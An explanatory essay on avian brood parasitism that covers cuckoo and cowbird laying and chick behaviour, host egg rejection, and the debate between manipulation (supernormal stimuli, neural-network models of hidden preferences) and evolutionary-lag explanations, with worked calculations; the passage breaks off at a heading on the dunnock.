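# Brood parasitism and the exploitation of recognition cues

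## What brood parasites do and what their hosts must decide

In brood parasitism, an animal leaves its young for others to raise. Some insects and fishes do this, but the best-known cases are birds that lay their eggs in the nests of other species. The bird that lays is the brood parasite, and the bird whose nest and parental care it uses is the host. Many species do this only occasionally and otherwise tend their own nests. Obligate brood parasites never raise their own young. They make up about 1 per cent of bird species, and the habit has evolved independently seven times, in four orders, according to Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014), in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites*. Biologists study them closely because a host feeds the parasite's young with the same behaviour it normally uses to feed its own.

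### A cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest

The common cuckoo breeds across most of Europe and northern Asia and regularly parasitises the reed warbler, a small songbird. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, describes what happens at a parasitised nest, largely from his own fieldwork in the English fens. The warbler lays at dawn, and her clutch is usually four eggs. While she is still laying her clutch, a female cuckoo arrives in the late afternoon, when the owners are more likely to be away. The cuckoo removes one warbler egg, lays one of her own in its place and leaves, all in under ten seconds.

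Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Why cuckoos remove host eggs*, later timed laying more exactly by filming common cuckoos at nests of the Oriental reed warbler, a related host in north-eastern China. Laying took an average of 5.1 seconds in nests that held eggs and 8.1 seconds in empty ones, compared with 20 to 103 minutes in non-parasitic birds. Laying quickly protects the cuckoo, because hosts attack laying females and occasionally kill them.

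The same films bear on the old question of why the cuckoo takes an egg. Davies's experiments gave no evidence for one suggestion, that hosts would notice an extra egg. Wang and colleagues put a soft blue stick in some nests instead of eggs. All twelve cuckoos filmed at these nests bit the stick, but only four carried it off. The twelve laid as fast as cuckoos that had a real egg to bite. On this account, biting helps the female push out her own egg, and the loss of the warbler egg is a by-product. It is unclear why biting would help.

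Although secretive, the female cuckoo often gives a loud chuckling call after laying. York and Davies found in *Female cuckoo calls misdirect host defences towards the wrong enemy* that this call, which resembles a hawk's, makes the parasitism more likely to succeed.

Cuckoos lay only every second day and keep the egg warm inside the body for the extra day, as Folk (2025) explains in *The evolution of brood parasitism in birds*. The cuckoo's egg therefore needs about a day less incubation than the warbler's own eggs, and it hatches first. The chick, still naked and blind, then heaves the other eggs and any hatchlings over the rim of the nest. Davies says this happens a few hours after hatching. In the deep nests of the larger great reed warbler, it begins after two days on average, as Anderson, Moskát and colleagues (2009) report in *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence*.

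Eviction is hard work for a hatchling. Anderson and colleagues compared cuckoo chicks that had to clear the nest with chicks whose nests the researchers had emptied. At six to eight days old, the evictors were nearly 5 grams lighter, though they caught up before leaving the nest at about 85 grams. The mother could have removed the eggs far more easily, but hosts typically abandon a nest that holds only one foreign egg, so the warbler's eggs have to stay until the cuckoo has hatched.

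The pair feeds the lone chick for about 20 days in the nest and for another two weeks after it leaves, while it grows to six times the weight of either foster parent. They raise none of their own young from this attempt, and they might have nested again in the weeks they spent feeding the cuckoo. Common redstarts are among the few hosts that fare better. They nest in cavities, where cuckoo chicks often fail to evict their nestmates and die. Female cuckoos also have trouble laying there. *The common redstart as a suitable model to study cuckoo-host coevolution* describes recordings in which 12 of 27 cuckoo eggs landed outside the nest cup, where the redstarts ignored them.

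### Parasites that share the nest

The brown-headed cowbird is the most widespread obligate brood parasite in North America. A female watches nests by day, remembers where they are and returns to lay before the host starts incubating. *The Brown-Headed Cowbird* (Peer, Rivers and colleagues, 2017) gives an estimate of 25 to 60 eggs per female a year, though genetic studies suggest fewer. A common cuckoo averages eight. Cowbirds have laid in the nests of nearly 250 species and fledged from those of more than 140, with hosts weighing from 8 to 110 grams.

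The cowbird chick leaves the host's eggs and young in the nest and competes with the young for food. It begs more intensely than they do and, in the nests of small hosts, is also the largest chick, which the parents tend to feed first. Kilner, Madden and Hauber, in *Brood parasitic cowbird nestlings use host young to procure resources*, found that the cowbird benefits from the host young even though it is unrelated to them, because parents bring more food when they are present and the cowbird grows faster as a result.

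How much a host loses to a cowbird depends on the host's species. Bell's vireo, a small songbird of the central United States, raises only the cowbird when parasitised. The dickcissel, which breeds in the same Kansas grassland, typically raises several of its own young alongside the parasite, and the young of some large hosts outcompete the cowbird altogether. These differences affect what a host risks by defending itself. A reed warbler that keeps a cuckoo egg will almost certainly raise none of its own young from that brood, so it risks little by trying to remove the egg, even clumsily. But a dickcissel that deserts its nest, or cracks its own eggs while removing a cowbird's, may lose chicks it would have raised.

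Some brood parasites kill their nestmates, and others share the nest with them. Atkinson reports in *Parasites benefit by sharing* that about half the known brood parasites kill. Folk's survey shows how the two habits are distributed across the seven lineages.

| Lineage | Species | Region | Do chicks kill nestmates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cuckoo and its relatives | 57 | Eurasia, Africa, Australia | In some species |
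| Striped cuckoo and its relatives | 3 | Central and South America | Yes |
| *Clamator* cuckoos | 4 | Eurasia, Africa | No |
| Honeyguides | 17 | Africa | Yes |
| Indigobirds, whydahs and cuckoo-finch | 20 | Africa | No |
| Cowbirds | 6 | North and South America | No |
| Black-headed duck | 1 | South America | No |

These hundred or so parasites exploit many more host species. More than a sixth of all bird species raise another species' chicks at some point, according to an estimate in Knowable Magazine.

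### The host's three decisions

Before there is a foreign egg to recognise, hosts can defend themselves by mobbing the adult parasite or sitting tight on their own eggs. Once the parasite has laid, the host must decide whether to keep the egg, whether to keep the chick, and how much to feed it. Behavioural ecologists use "decision" for any behaviour that could have gone another way, without implying deliberation. Acceptance means keeping and caring for a foreign egg or chick, and rejection means removing it or deserting the nest.

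A host has the most information when it is judging an egg. It can compare the egg's background colour, spotting and size with what it has learned of its own eggs or with the rest of the clutch. It can also use the circumstances in which the egg appears. Davies and a colleague put model eggs into reed warbler nests and found that the warblers were more likely to reject a model if it looked unlike their own eggs, if it appeared at dawn instead of in the afternoon, or if a stuffed cuckoo stood on the nest. The warblers rejected any model that appeared before they had begun to lay, however good the match.

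Hosts scrutinise chicks far less. Rosalyn Gloag, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Sydney, told Knowable Magazine that most birds recognise their young mainly by location, and that the question is just "Is it my nest?" One exception is the fan-tailed gerygone, a small songbird whose own chicks come in two colour varieties. It throws out a shining bronze-cuckoo chick that matches neither.

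Parents adjust how often they bring food according to what they see, mainly open mouths, and what they hear. A cuckoo chick makes up for having only one mouth with a rapid call that sounds like a whole brood.

Egg colour, the place where a chick sits and the rate at which it calls are all cues, meaning perceptible features that an animal or a computer program responds to. A response rule maps cues to actions. A feeding rule, for example, sets how many trips a host makes for a given amount of calling and gaping. Natural selection favours hosts that leave more surviving young, but a host cannot directly perceive which chicks are its own. It has to use a proxy, a cue that stands in for what matters but does not always match it. Where no parasites live, nearly every chick in a host's nest is its own, so the host loses almost nothing by treating them all as its own. Where cuckoos lay, the nest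 may hold a chick that is not the host's.

A host that relies on proxies can keep a parasite (false acceptance) or discard one of its own eggs or chicks (false rejection). Reed warblers sometimes make both errors at once, throwing out one of their own eggs and keeping a well-matched cuckoo egg. No rule eliminates both errors as long as the two kinds of egg overlap in appearance. Each host has an acceptance threshold, which is how much an egg or chick can differ from its own before the host rejects it. A stricter threshold catches more parasites but also leads the host to reject more of its own odd-looking eggs. Mimicry, a resemblance that evolved because it leads the receiver to respond as it would to the thing imitated, makes this trade-off worse for the host because a closer match leaves less difference to detect.

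Hosts and parasites shape each other's evolution. Hosts that recognise foreign eggs leave more young. This favours parasites whose eggs go undetected, which in turn favours more discriminating hosts. Biologists call this repeated adaptation and counter-adaptation a coevolutionary arms race. The cuckoo's habits closely fit the warbler's reactions. It lays a matching egg in the afternoon, after the host has begun its clutch, on a visit too short for the owners to notice. Songbirds that cuckoos cannot use, because they nest in holes too small for a laying cuckoo or feed their chicks on seeds, show little rejection of odd eggs. This suggests that rejection evolved as a defence against cuckoos and not as part of ordinary nest-keeping.

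### Cuckoos that specialise

The common cuckoo frequently uses around thirty host species, whose eggs range from plain blue to heavily spotted, so no single type of cuckoo egg could match them all. Each female tends to favour one host species and lays one type of egg, which matches that host's eggs more or less well. Biologists call these host-specific lines of females gentes (singular gens), and Davies counts at least fifteen distinct cuckoo egg types in Europe. Observations in Japan showed individual males mating with females that specialised on different hosts, which would keep the gentes together as one species.

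Researchers have found it hard to establish how the lines persist. When Davies wrote, geneticists had looked for differences between gentes and found none. Fifteen years later, Feeney and colleagues could cite an estimate that some cuckoo races had been associated with their hosts for 65,000 to 80,000 years. The simplest theory is that egg type passes only from mother to daughter. Folk regards the African cuckoo-finch as the clearest case, and notes that common cuckoos do not inherit specialised traits exclusively from their mothers. A young female must also find the host that her eggs suit. Ornithologists long supposed that she learns which host to use from the birds that reared her, but the one experiment on captive cuckoos that Davies could cite did not support this.

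### The puzzle of acceptance

Some hosts behave roughly as these high stakes would lead one to expect, rejecting whatever is plainly foreign and being fooled only by good imitations. The tawny-flanked prinia, a small African songbird, rejects many of the eggs that cuckoo-finches lay in its nests, even though cuckoo-finch females collectively match most of the prinia's egg colours closely.

The dunnock, one of the common cuckoo's favourite hosts in Britain, lays unmarked turquoise blue eggs but accepts the pale brown, densely spotted egg that the cuckoo lays in its nest. In southern Africa, bulbuls apparently tolerate the Jacobin cuckoo's plain white egg among their own spotted ones.

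Many host species usually accept eggs that look unlike their own. Davies collected experiments in which researchers put such eggs into hosts' nests, and counted a species as an acceptor if it rejected fewer than a quarter of them. By this measure, 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts and 27 of 51 cowbird hosts were acceptors. The figures are rough, since the studies used different model eggs and populations of one species can differ, but the gap between accepting and rejecting species is too wide to be explained by differences in method.

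Even hosts that reject badly matched eggs keep feeding a common cuckoo chick, although its mouth is brighter and redder than their own nestlings' and it soon outgrows its foster parents.

Biologists have offered three main explanations for why hosts accept parasites. The first is manipulation, in which parasites present stimuli that trigger parental behaviour so effectively that the host cannot withhold it. The second is evolutionary lag, in which a defence would benefit the host but has not yet evolved or spread. The third is equilibrium, in which accepting is at least as good for the host as any available alternative, given what it can lose by rejecting and how rare parasitism is.

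## The view that parasites trigger responses hosts cannot withhold

The manipulation view grew out of a wider dispute about what animal signals are for. Biologists had commonly treated signals as a way for animals to share information to their mutual benefit. In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that many signals are better understood as attempts by the sender to control the receiver. Hurd's encyclopaedia entry on honest signalling describes their idea of "hypnotic" signals, which overwhelm a receiver's senses and make it serve the sender against its own interests. Receivers then evolve resistance, which favours still more extravagant signals.

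In *Animal signals*, Krebs and Dawkins (1984) explained why an animal would be open to such control. Animals benefit from predicting what others will do, so they attend closely to small signs of it, which Krebs and Dawkins called mind-reading. This attention gives a manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". A parent songbird, for example, benefits from judging its nestlings' hunger by their gaping and calling, and a cuckoo chick that gapes and calls can set off the same response. "Manipulation" here means that selection shaped the signal through its effect on the receiver, at the receiver's expense, whether or not the cuckoo intends anything.

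Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), applied this thinking to the puzzle of why cuckoo hosts detect eggs so well and nestlings so badly. They compared the host to a heroin addict. In the summary given by Wadhawan in *Evolutionary arms races and life* (2013), the addict knows that the drug is killing him but keeps taking it because it acts on his nervous system and makes him crave more. The cuckoo chick's bright gape and loud calls would affect its foster parents in a similar way, as a supernormal stimulus, meaning one that draws a stronger response than any natural object the response evolved for. Unlike a mimetic egg, a supernormal chick need not resemble the host's own.

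Dawkins developed the idea in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), which describes how genes can affect the world outside the body that carries them, including the behaviour of other animals. On this view, a cuckoo's genes influence a warbler's feeding trips as well as the colour of the cuckoo's own mouth. *Arms Races and Manipulation, Part II* (2006), a reader's notes on the book, records his comparison with the male nightingale, whose song acts like a drug on the female's reproductive cycle. If courtship can affect another bird's physiology in this way, it is less surprising that a cuckoo chick's begging might too.

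Dawkins did not think the comparison with a drug settled the matter. In *Constraints on Perfection*, an earlier chapter of the same book, he points out that a monkey may fall because a branch is weaker than it looks, and that no rule for choosing branches could prevent every such fall. But if the branch is a camouflaged python, the monkey has made a mistake that another animal evolved to cause. He puts the robin that feeds a cuckoo in the same class, calling its mistake "a recurrent blunder, afflicting generation after generation of robins", and asks why selection does not remove the weakness.

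### Why the parasite tends to be ahead

Hosts remain exploitable partly because they face weaker selection than parasites do. Every ancestor of a living cuckoo, back to the first obligate parasites in its line, survived because a host kept the egg and fed the chick. Many of a reed warbler's ancestors bred without ever finding a cuckoo in the nest, so being easy to fool did not reduce their breeding success. Dawkins named this the rare-enemy effect, in which animals may be poorly defended against an enemy that few of their ancestors met.

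A rough calculation suggests that a cuckoo can gain about ten times as much from getting more of its eggs accepted as a reed warbler can from rejecting them all. Davies gives a parasitism rate of 6 per cent for reed warbler nests across Britain. A parasitised nest still holds three of the warbler's usual four eggs. Suppose a mutant warbler removed every cuckoo egg without making mistakes or suffering any other disadvantage. Over 100 nests, warblers that accept cuckoos would keep 94 × 4 = 376 of their own eggs, and the mutant would keep 376 + (6 × 3) = 394, an advantage of about 5 per cent. Now suppose that a mutation in the cuckoo raised the share of its eggs that hosts accept from 50 to 75 per cent. It would leave 50 per cent more young.

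The two sides also differ in what they lose by failing. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle, after the fable in which the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. More generally, a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. A young cuckoo rejected by its host dies without breeding, whereas a warbler fooled by a cuckoo loses a brood but may nest again that summer or the next year. Genes that make warblers easy to fool can therefore still be passed on through other broods.

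*Life-dinner principle*, a textbook page from Frozen Evolution, applies the same reasoning to parasites in general. A parasite that loses to its host usually dies, while a host that loses usually gives up only part of its reproduction. Parasites often evolve to do less damage because they depend on a living host. The common cuckoo needs its foster parents alive but has no use for their young, so it destroys the whole brood. The warbler therefore loses more in each encounter than many hosts do, but still less than the cuckoo stands to lose.

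In predators and prey, these two asymmetries can oppose each other, because the prey has more to lose but may seldom meet that particular predator. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko call this a tug of war in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*. Between cuckoos and hosts, however, both asymmetries favour the parasite.

They explain why the parasite would be ahead, but not why the host would fail to catch up. Dawkins himself cites a calculation by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane that, under plausible assumptions, an advantage of one in a thousand is enough to carry a rare mutation through a whole population in a few thousand generations. The imaginary warbler's advantage is about fifty times that. Small songbirds can breed at a year old, and some cuckoo races have used their hosts for tens of thousands of years. Either the right mutation has not appeared in all that time, or something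 cancels its advantage.

According to *Arms Races and Manipulation, Part II*, Dawkins argued that a host that recognises a cuckoo egg can save a whole breeding cycle, whereas one that recognises a nearly grown cuckoo saves a few days at most, probably too late to breed again. Selection against feeding the chick could therefore be weak even if the chick had no special power over its foster parents. Dawkins and Krebs also considered the possibility that an arms race ends with one side reaching its optimum and keeping the other from reaching its own. A cuckoo that hosts reliably feed would be an example.

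### Where a supernormal response could come from

Even birds that have no dealings with cuckoos can respond most strongly to something their own offspring never show. Davies describes experiments in which Baerends and Drent made a model egg, slightly larger and more finely speckled than a herring gull's, that the gulls preferred to their own. Cuckoos do not lay in gull nests, so the preference cannot have evolved because of them. Davies notes that cuckoo eggs also tend to be larger and more finely speckled than the eggs of their hosts.

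The gulls' response is an example of a hidden preference, a response bias that selection did not produce directly and that appears only in response to a new stimulus. In 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak proposed that such biases arise readily in any system that has to tell similar things apart. They wanted to explain the long tails and other ornaments of male birds, and they used artificial neural networks as simple models of the female's visual system.

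Kamo (2000) describes the model in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, and he later rebuilt it with colleagues. The network receives a crude picture of a bird on a "retina" of six by six cells. The cells pass signals to ten hidden units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results. The hidden units feed a single output, which determines how likely the network is to accept the bird as a mate.

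In Kamo's version, a procedure modelled on natural selection sets the weights. A network scores well if it accepts a long-tailed bird, which represents a male of the right species. It loses points if it accepts a random pattern or a short-tailed bird, which represents another species. The better networks leave more copies, with random changes to their weights, until the networks sort the pictures correctly.

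Enquist and Arak then tested their trained networks on pictures not used in the selection. Some birds with even longer tails drew a stronger response than the correct male. Psychologists have found a similar effect, called peak shift, in live animals. An animal that has learned to respond to a long tail and ignore a short one may respond most strongly to a tail longer than either.

The bias is possible because selection acts only on responses to the patterns that appear in training. If each of the 36 retinal cells is either on or off, the retina can receive 2³⁶ patterns, or about 69 billion. Training covers very few of them, but the weights produce some response to every one. If a longer tail has made acceptance more likely, extra length may raise the response further, even though no network gained by accepting an extra-long tail.

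A sender can find such a bias without knowing anything about the network. Bullock and Cliff (1996), in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, describe how this happened in a second model, which Enquist and Arak published in 1994. It paired one network with one signal, a five-by-five grid of coloured squares. The program first held the signal fixed and tried 100 slightly altered networks, keeping any that was better at telling the signal from other patterns. It then held the network fixed and tried 100 altered signals, keeping any that the network recognised more reliably. After 500 rounds, the signals were bright and symmetrical, although the scoring did not directly reward either feature. By the same process, cuckoo chicks whose calls happened to draw more food would survive better, and their calls would spread.

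In this model, a single score rewarded both the network and the signal because both gained from correct recognition, whereas a cuckoo gains when its host makes a mistake. The simulation shows that blind trial and error can find a hidden preference, but not how long that preference would last if acting on it did harm.

### Objections to the networks

Kamo, with Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa, repeated the 1993 study using the same network layout and training pictures. Their networks accepted some unfamiliar birds that resembled the correct male, but none more readily than the correct male. The networks learned much better when they had to reject a fixed set of twenty random patterns than when the patterns changed every generation. Kamo called the original result "completely wrong" and concluded that poor training had produced it.

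That claim is too strong if he means that such biases do not occur. He showed that they are not inevitable, since longer and more careful training removed them from this network. Real birds may not have had such training. Hosts evolved their feeding response mostly around their own chicks and had little exposure to much larger and louder mouths. The evidence from the gull experiments also does not depend on any network.

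Bullock and Cliff reproduced the symmetrical signals of Enquist and Arak's 1994 model but traced them to how the program presented each pattern, in four positions a quarter turn apart. When they used sixteen positions instead, the signals became bold, nearly uniform blocks of colour, even if they had started out perfectly symmetrical. The dominant colour depended on the network's initial weights. The networks did have hidden preferences, but the modellers' choices largely determined them, so no one can work out from such a model what a warbler will find irresistible.

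Marian Stamp Dawkins and Guilford (1995) argued in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* that very simple networks may differ in important respects from real animals' recognition systems, and that the networks' responses to exaggerated signals may not closely resemble peak shift.

The most serious difficulty for the manipulation view is selection on the receiver. A hidden preference does hosts no harm while no parasite exploits it. Once one does, hosts with a weaker preference should leave more young, and the preference should decline. In a further simulation by Kamo, signals became more exaggerated when networks learned their recognition afresh each generation than when they inherited it. Each fresh network learned to prefer the current signal, and the program then showed it that signal beside a mutant. The more effective signal passed to the next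 generation, while the program reset the network's weights to their starting state.

One likely reason is that a network that always starts afresh cannot build up resistance over generations. Real hosts learn what their own eggs look like, but the way they learn is inherited, and selection can change it.

### Redondo's version, and how to test it

Tomás Redondo gave the view its most developed form for cuckoos in 1993, with what he called the manipulative interference model, and later defended it in an exchange of letters, Redondo and Lotem's *Manipulative begging by parasitic cuckoo nestlings and paradoxical host behaviour*. In the model, a parasitic chick is at a disadvantage because it may look wrong, or be alone in a nest where the parents would normally be feeding several young. Parents that fed it only as much as its appearance warranted would underfeed it, and might let it starve without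 ever throwing it out. The chick compensates by exaggerating features that normally mark a nestling as worth feeding, such as large size or great hunger.

Redondo pointed to the great spotted cuckoo, which grows up alongside magpie chicks of similar size. The magpie chicks beg at low rates that reflect how hungry they are, while the cuckoos beg much more, whether hungry or not. He argued that the common cuckoo's brood-like call also fits the model. Arnon Lotem, the biologist who replied to him, agreed that this was a form of manipulation.

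Exaggerated begging alone does not prove the model, however. A chick raised with its siblings harms them if it takes too much food, but a cuckoo chick has no relatives in the nest. It might therefore beg harder even if its hosts had never evolved any tendency to reject or neglect it. Redondo accepted that no one yet had unambiguous evidence that such begging evolved to counter rejection.

His model is also broad, since the host's weakness could come from a feeding rule that is useful with its own young or from a hidden preference that its senses prevent it from losing. This makes the model hard to refute as a whole, but more specific versions can be tested. If parasites exploit a bias that already exists, their exaggerated signals should work the first time a host meets them, even in species with no history of parasitism. Finding that such hosts accept the chick is not enough, because evolutionary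 lag would lead to the same result: birds that have never met a parasite have had no reason to evolve a defence. Better evidence would be a host with no such history that feeds the parasite more than its own young of the same size and hunger, or that brings more food when researchers add the exaggerated call or gape to its own brood.

If evolutionary lag alone explains why hosts respond, resistance should spread over many generations of exposure to the parasite. But if hosts cannot lose the bias, even those with a long history of parasitism should keep responding.

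Some parasites do not seem to rely on a signal that works on every host. According to Grim (2013), in *Perspectives and Debates*, the chicks of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, hatch with a begging call suited to their main host. If researchers move a chick to another species' nest, it gradually changes its call to match that of the new host's young. The chick would not need to make this change if its original call compelled any parent to bring food.

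### Whether hosts really cannot refuse

The view is false if taken literally to mean that no host can resist a begging parasite. Reed warblers sometimes abandon a cuckoo chick despite its gape and calls. Grim attributes this to the length of time the chick spends in the nest, which is longer than a warbler brood would need, and notes that better visual or vocal mimicry would not help the cuckoo against this defence. The fan-tailed gerygone throws out cuckoo chicks that do not match its own.

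The comparison with heroin also conflates the claim that an individual warbler can only feed a begging cuckoo with the claim that warblers could never evolve a better response. The first could be true without the second. The addict illustrates only the first, and not very well, because he knows that the drug is harming him, whereas there is no sign that a warbler knows the chick is not its own.

Whether a better response could evolve depends partly on what disadvantages it would bring. Dawkins discusses a similar problem with moths that fly into candles. On one account, a moth flies straight by keeping a constant angle to a distant light such as the moon. Near a candle, the same habit makes it spiral into the flame. Steering by lights benefits moths even though it sometimes kills them. Moths that could tell candles from stars might even do worse on average, if the ability had disadvantages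 that outweighed the benefit of avoiding an occasional death by burning.

A host's feeding rule may persist for the same reason. Giving most food to the widest and loudest mouth is disastrous when the mouth belongs to a cuckoo, but 94 per cent of British reed warbler nests contain no cuckoo. In those nests, a parent that held back from strong begging would sometimes starve its own hungriest chick. In the earlier calculation, even a perfect defence against cuckoo eggs gained only about 5 per cent, so a defence that reduced the success of ordinary broods by more than that would not spread. Resisting a cuckoo chick would gain less because the cuckoo has already thrown out the host's eggs, so an even smaller loss in ordinary broods would be enough to preserve the feeding rule.

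If the feeding response persists because it benefits the host's own chicks, hosts can withhold food, but those that did so would usually leave fewer young. The cuckoo still manipulates its foster parents, and its exaggerated signals still explain how it gets enough to eat. Redondo allowed for this explanation when he wrote that costs could keep hosts from evolving rejection.

The stronger claim would require a host whose senses could not support any better rule, including one that would not harm its own young. Redondo mentioned perceptual constraints as a possibility but gave no example in his letter. Poor eyesight is an unlikely constraint in reed warblers, which can reject an egg because its spots look different, yet feed a chick several times their size.

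## The view that hosts have not yet had time to evolve a defence

If evolutionary lag explains why a bird accepts a cuckoo's egg, its species may have met the parasite too recently, or too seldom, for a defence to become common. The bird need not have poor senses or face a signal it cannot resist. If the parasite stays, the species should eventually evolve a defence.

Stephen Rothstein proposed the idea in 1975, after putting badly matched model eggs into the nests of many species that brown-headed cowbirds use. Takasu (1999) recounts in *The role of theoretical models explaining the relationships between brood parasites and their hosts* that nearly every species either almost always accepted the models or almost always rejected them. Rothstein argued that the accepting species lacked the genes for rejection. Once a mutation for rejection appeared, it would help its carriers so much that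 it would soon spread through the whole species, which would explain why he found so few species in between.

Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke found a different pattern among hosts of the common cuckoo in 1989. Rejection rates ranged from zero to 100 per cent, and many species had intermediate rates. They suggested that rejection was still spreading in these species. Cuckoos usually parasitise a small share of nests, so a bird that rejects their eggs gains little on average, and the habit spreads slowly.

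Rothstein argues that the mutation for rejecting foreign eggs has not yet arisen in accepting species, in which case practically none of their members should reject one. Davies and Brooke argue that the mutation has arisen but has not yet spread to most birds, so a minority should reject foreign eggs.

### How fast a defence could spread

A toy calculation, extending the earlier one for reed warblers, gives a rough idea of how long rejection takes to spread. As before, parasitised acceptors lose the whole brood, while parasitised rejecters save three of their four eggs. Rejection has no other disadvantage, and young birds inherit the habit through a single gene, as if each had only one parent.

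Assume that hosts raise four young of their own from an unparasitised nest, and that from a parasitised nest rejecters raise three and acceptors none. If cuckoos parasitise 20 per cent of nests, acceptors raise an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 young and rejecters raise (0.8 × 4) + (0.2 × 3) = 3.8. The ratio of rejecters to acceptors grows by a factor of 3.8 ÷ 3.2, or about 1.19, in each generation. If one bird in a thousand rejects at the start, the ratio rises from 1 to 999 to 1 to 1 in about 40 generations, because 1.19 to the power of 40 is roughly 1,000. At 2 per cent parasitism, the factor is only 1.015, and the same change takes about 455 generations.

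| Nests parasitised | Young per acceptor pair | Young per rejecter pair | Generations for rejecters to go from 0.1% to 50% | Generations from 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.92 | 3.98 | 455 | 145 |
| 6% | 3.76 | 3.94 | 148 | 47 |
| 20% | 3.20 | 3.80 | 40 | 13 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 3.50 | 12 | 4 |

A generation of small songbirds lasts about two years, so 40 generations take roughly 80 years and 455 take roughly 900. Rare parasitism can therefore delay a defence by centuries, but not easily by the tens of thousands of years that some races of the common cuckoo have used their hosts, let alone the roughly 3 million years that Feeney and colleagues give for some races of the greater honeyguide.

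Inheritance could lengthen the delay a great deal. Birds carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. If a bird rejects only when both its copies are of the rejecting kind, and one copy in a thousand is of that kind at the start, then only one bird in a million rejects, and selection has almost nothing to act on. The rejecting kind would take about 5,400 generations to reach half of all copies at 20 per cent parasitism, and about 66,000 at 2 per cent.

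A useful new mutation can also be lost by chance. By a standard approximation in population genetics, the probability that a single new mutation survives is about twice its advantage. At 2 per cent parasitism, that probability is about 3 per cent, so most such mutations would disappear before they became common enough to spread steadily. Rare parasitism can therefore also keep a host in the state that Rothstein described.

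The toy calculation assumes that the parasite does not evolve. Kelly's 1987 model tracks the spread of mimicry among cuckoos as well as rejection among hosts. As mimicry improves, rejecters miss more cuckoo eggs and their advantage shrinks. Cuckoos also become scarcer as rejecters spread, which further slows the spread of rejection and, in Takasu's models, can stop it before every host rejects. The figures in the table are therefore closer to minimum estimates than to forecasts.

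### Acceptors among cuckoo and cowbird hosts

The lag view requires that accepting foreign eggs came before rejecting them. Songbirds that cuckoos cannot use as hosts rarely reject eggs, which supports this, and David Noble found the same pattern in Namibia.

The egg experiments Davies collected, on cuckoo hosts in Europe and Africa and cowbird hosts in the Americas, also show how many species fall between acceptance and rejection.

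| | Acceptors (under about 25% rejection) | Intermediate | Rejecters (over about 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo hosts (58 species) | 15 (26%) | 17 (29%) | 26 (45%) |
| Cowbird hosts (51 species) | 27 (53%) | 5 (10%) | 19 (37%) |

Compared with cuckoo hosts, cowbird hosts include twice the proportion of acceptors and a third of the proportion of intermediate species. Evolutionary lag could explain both differences. Brown-headed cowbirds spread across much of North America in the past two hundred years as people cleared forests for farmland, so many of their hosts may have encountered them only recently. Cowbirds also tend to parasitise a larger share of nests than cuckoos do, so a host species that starts to evolve rejection should do so quickly. In the toy calculation, rejecters go from a quarter to three-quarters of the population in 4 generations at 50 per cent parasitism and in 47 generations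 at 6 per cent. A survey of many species at one time would therefore find few cowbird hosts at an intermediate stage.

However, heavy parasitism should also move species out of the accepting group quickly. Two hundred years is about 100 generations, which is long enough for a species to change from accepting to rejecting at 20 per cent parasitism if the parasite destroys the brood and some birds already reject. Cowbirds usually do less damage than that, and they reached many hosts later. If these differences do not explain why so many species still accept, most acceptors must be species in which no useful mutation has appeared, as Rothstein supposed.

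Davies and Brooke found no relationship between how often a cuckoo host rejects eggs and how often cuckoos parasitise it. Davies counts this in favour of evolutionary lag, since hosts already at their best response should reject more where the danger is greater. But lag would also predict a relationship, because a host that has faced heavier parasitism should be further along in evolving a defence. Present rates of parasitism may be a poor guide to past ones, because successful defence can drive the parasite to another host. In central Japan, the meadow bunting was once the common cuckoo's main host. Cuckoos now rarely use it, and Hiroshi Nakamura attributed this to the bunting's ability to recognise their eggs.

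Puerto Rico has no record of brood parasites before cowbirds arrived, so its birds had not evolved a defence against them. *Anti-brood parasite strategies of naïve populations of nesting birds in Puerto Rico* nevertheless reports that these species already fell into distinct groups of acceptors and rejecters. The rejecters might have kept a defence from ancestors that met parasites elsewhere, or evolved one against females of their own species that lay in each other's nests. So a division between accepting and rejecting species does not prove that cowbirds caused it.

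### Old and new hosts of the cowbird

A more direct test is to compare hosts that have lived with the same parasite for different lengths of time. *Nest desertion and cowbird parasitism* (Hosoi and Rothstein, 2000) does this for 35 hosts of the brown-headed cowbird. Grassland and scrub birds have long shared their habitat with cowbirds, but many forest birds met them only when land clearing created edges between woods and fields.

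Hosoi and Rothstein measured desertion, a defence in which a bird abandons the nest and builds another. Birds may desert because of any disturbance, such as a visit from a predator, so desertion after parasitism is not necessarily a response to the parasite. In their study, old hosts deserted parasitised nests more often than new hosts did, and differences in predation did not explain this.

Davies regards this as perhaps the most convincing evidence for lag. The difference remained after Hosoi and Rothstein allowed for the share of its own young that each species loses to a cowbird. Among the old hosts, larger species, which lose fewer young, defended themselves less. Among the new hosts, defence was unrelated to losses. One would expect this if selection has had time to fit the old hosts' behaviour to the harm that cowbirds do, but not yet the new hosts' behaviour.

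The comparison is still between groups of species that live in different places, and something else about forests could make desertion less worthwhile there. Cowbirds lived in the Great Basin, Arizona and New Mexico long before settlers cleared the eastern forests, so how long a host has been exposed to them can depend on where it lives.

The prothonotary warbler, probably a recent host, may be an example of a species that lacks a defence. *Experiments and observations of prothonotary warblers* reports that the birds deserted 56 per cent of 151 nests in which a cowbird laid before the warbler's own first egg, but only about 6 per cent of 560 nests in which the cowbird laid after the warbler had started her clutch.

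Experimenters added a cowbird egg, another warbler's egg or a die to nests that were still empty. The warblers deserted 60 to 70 per cent of these nests. None of the three objects caused desertion once laying had begun.

The warblers seem to abandon a nest if anything appears in it too early, even a die, so deserting does not require them to recognise a cowbird's egg. This response is useful against cowbirds that lay too early, but it may have evolved for another reason. When a foreign egg appears among their own, the warblers usually stay, although they can desert and nest again. A shortage of nest sites did not explain this. One possible explanation suggested in the study is evolutionary lag, meaning that the warblers have not yet had time to evolve this defence.

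### The dunnock

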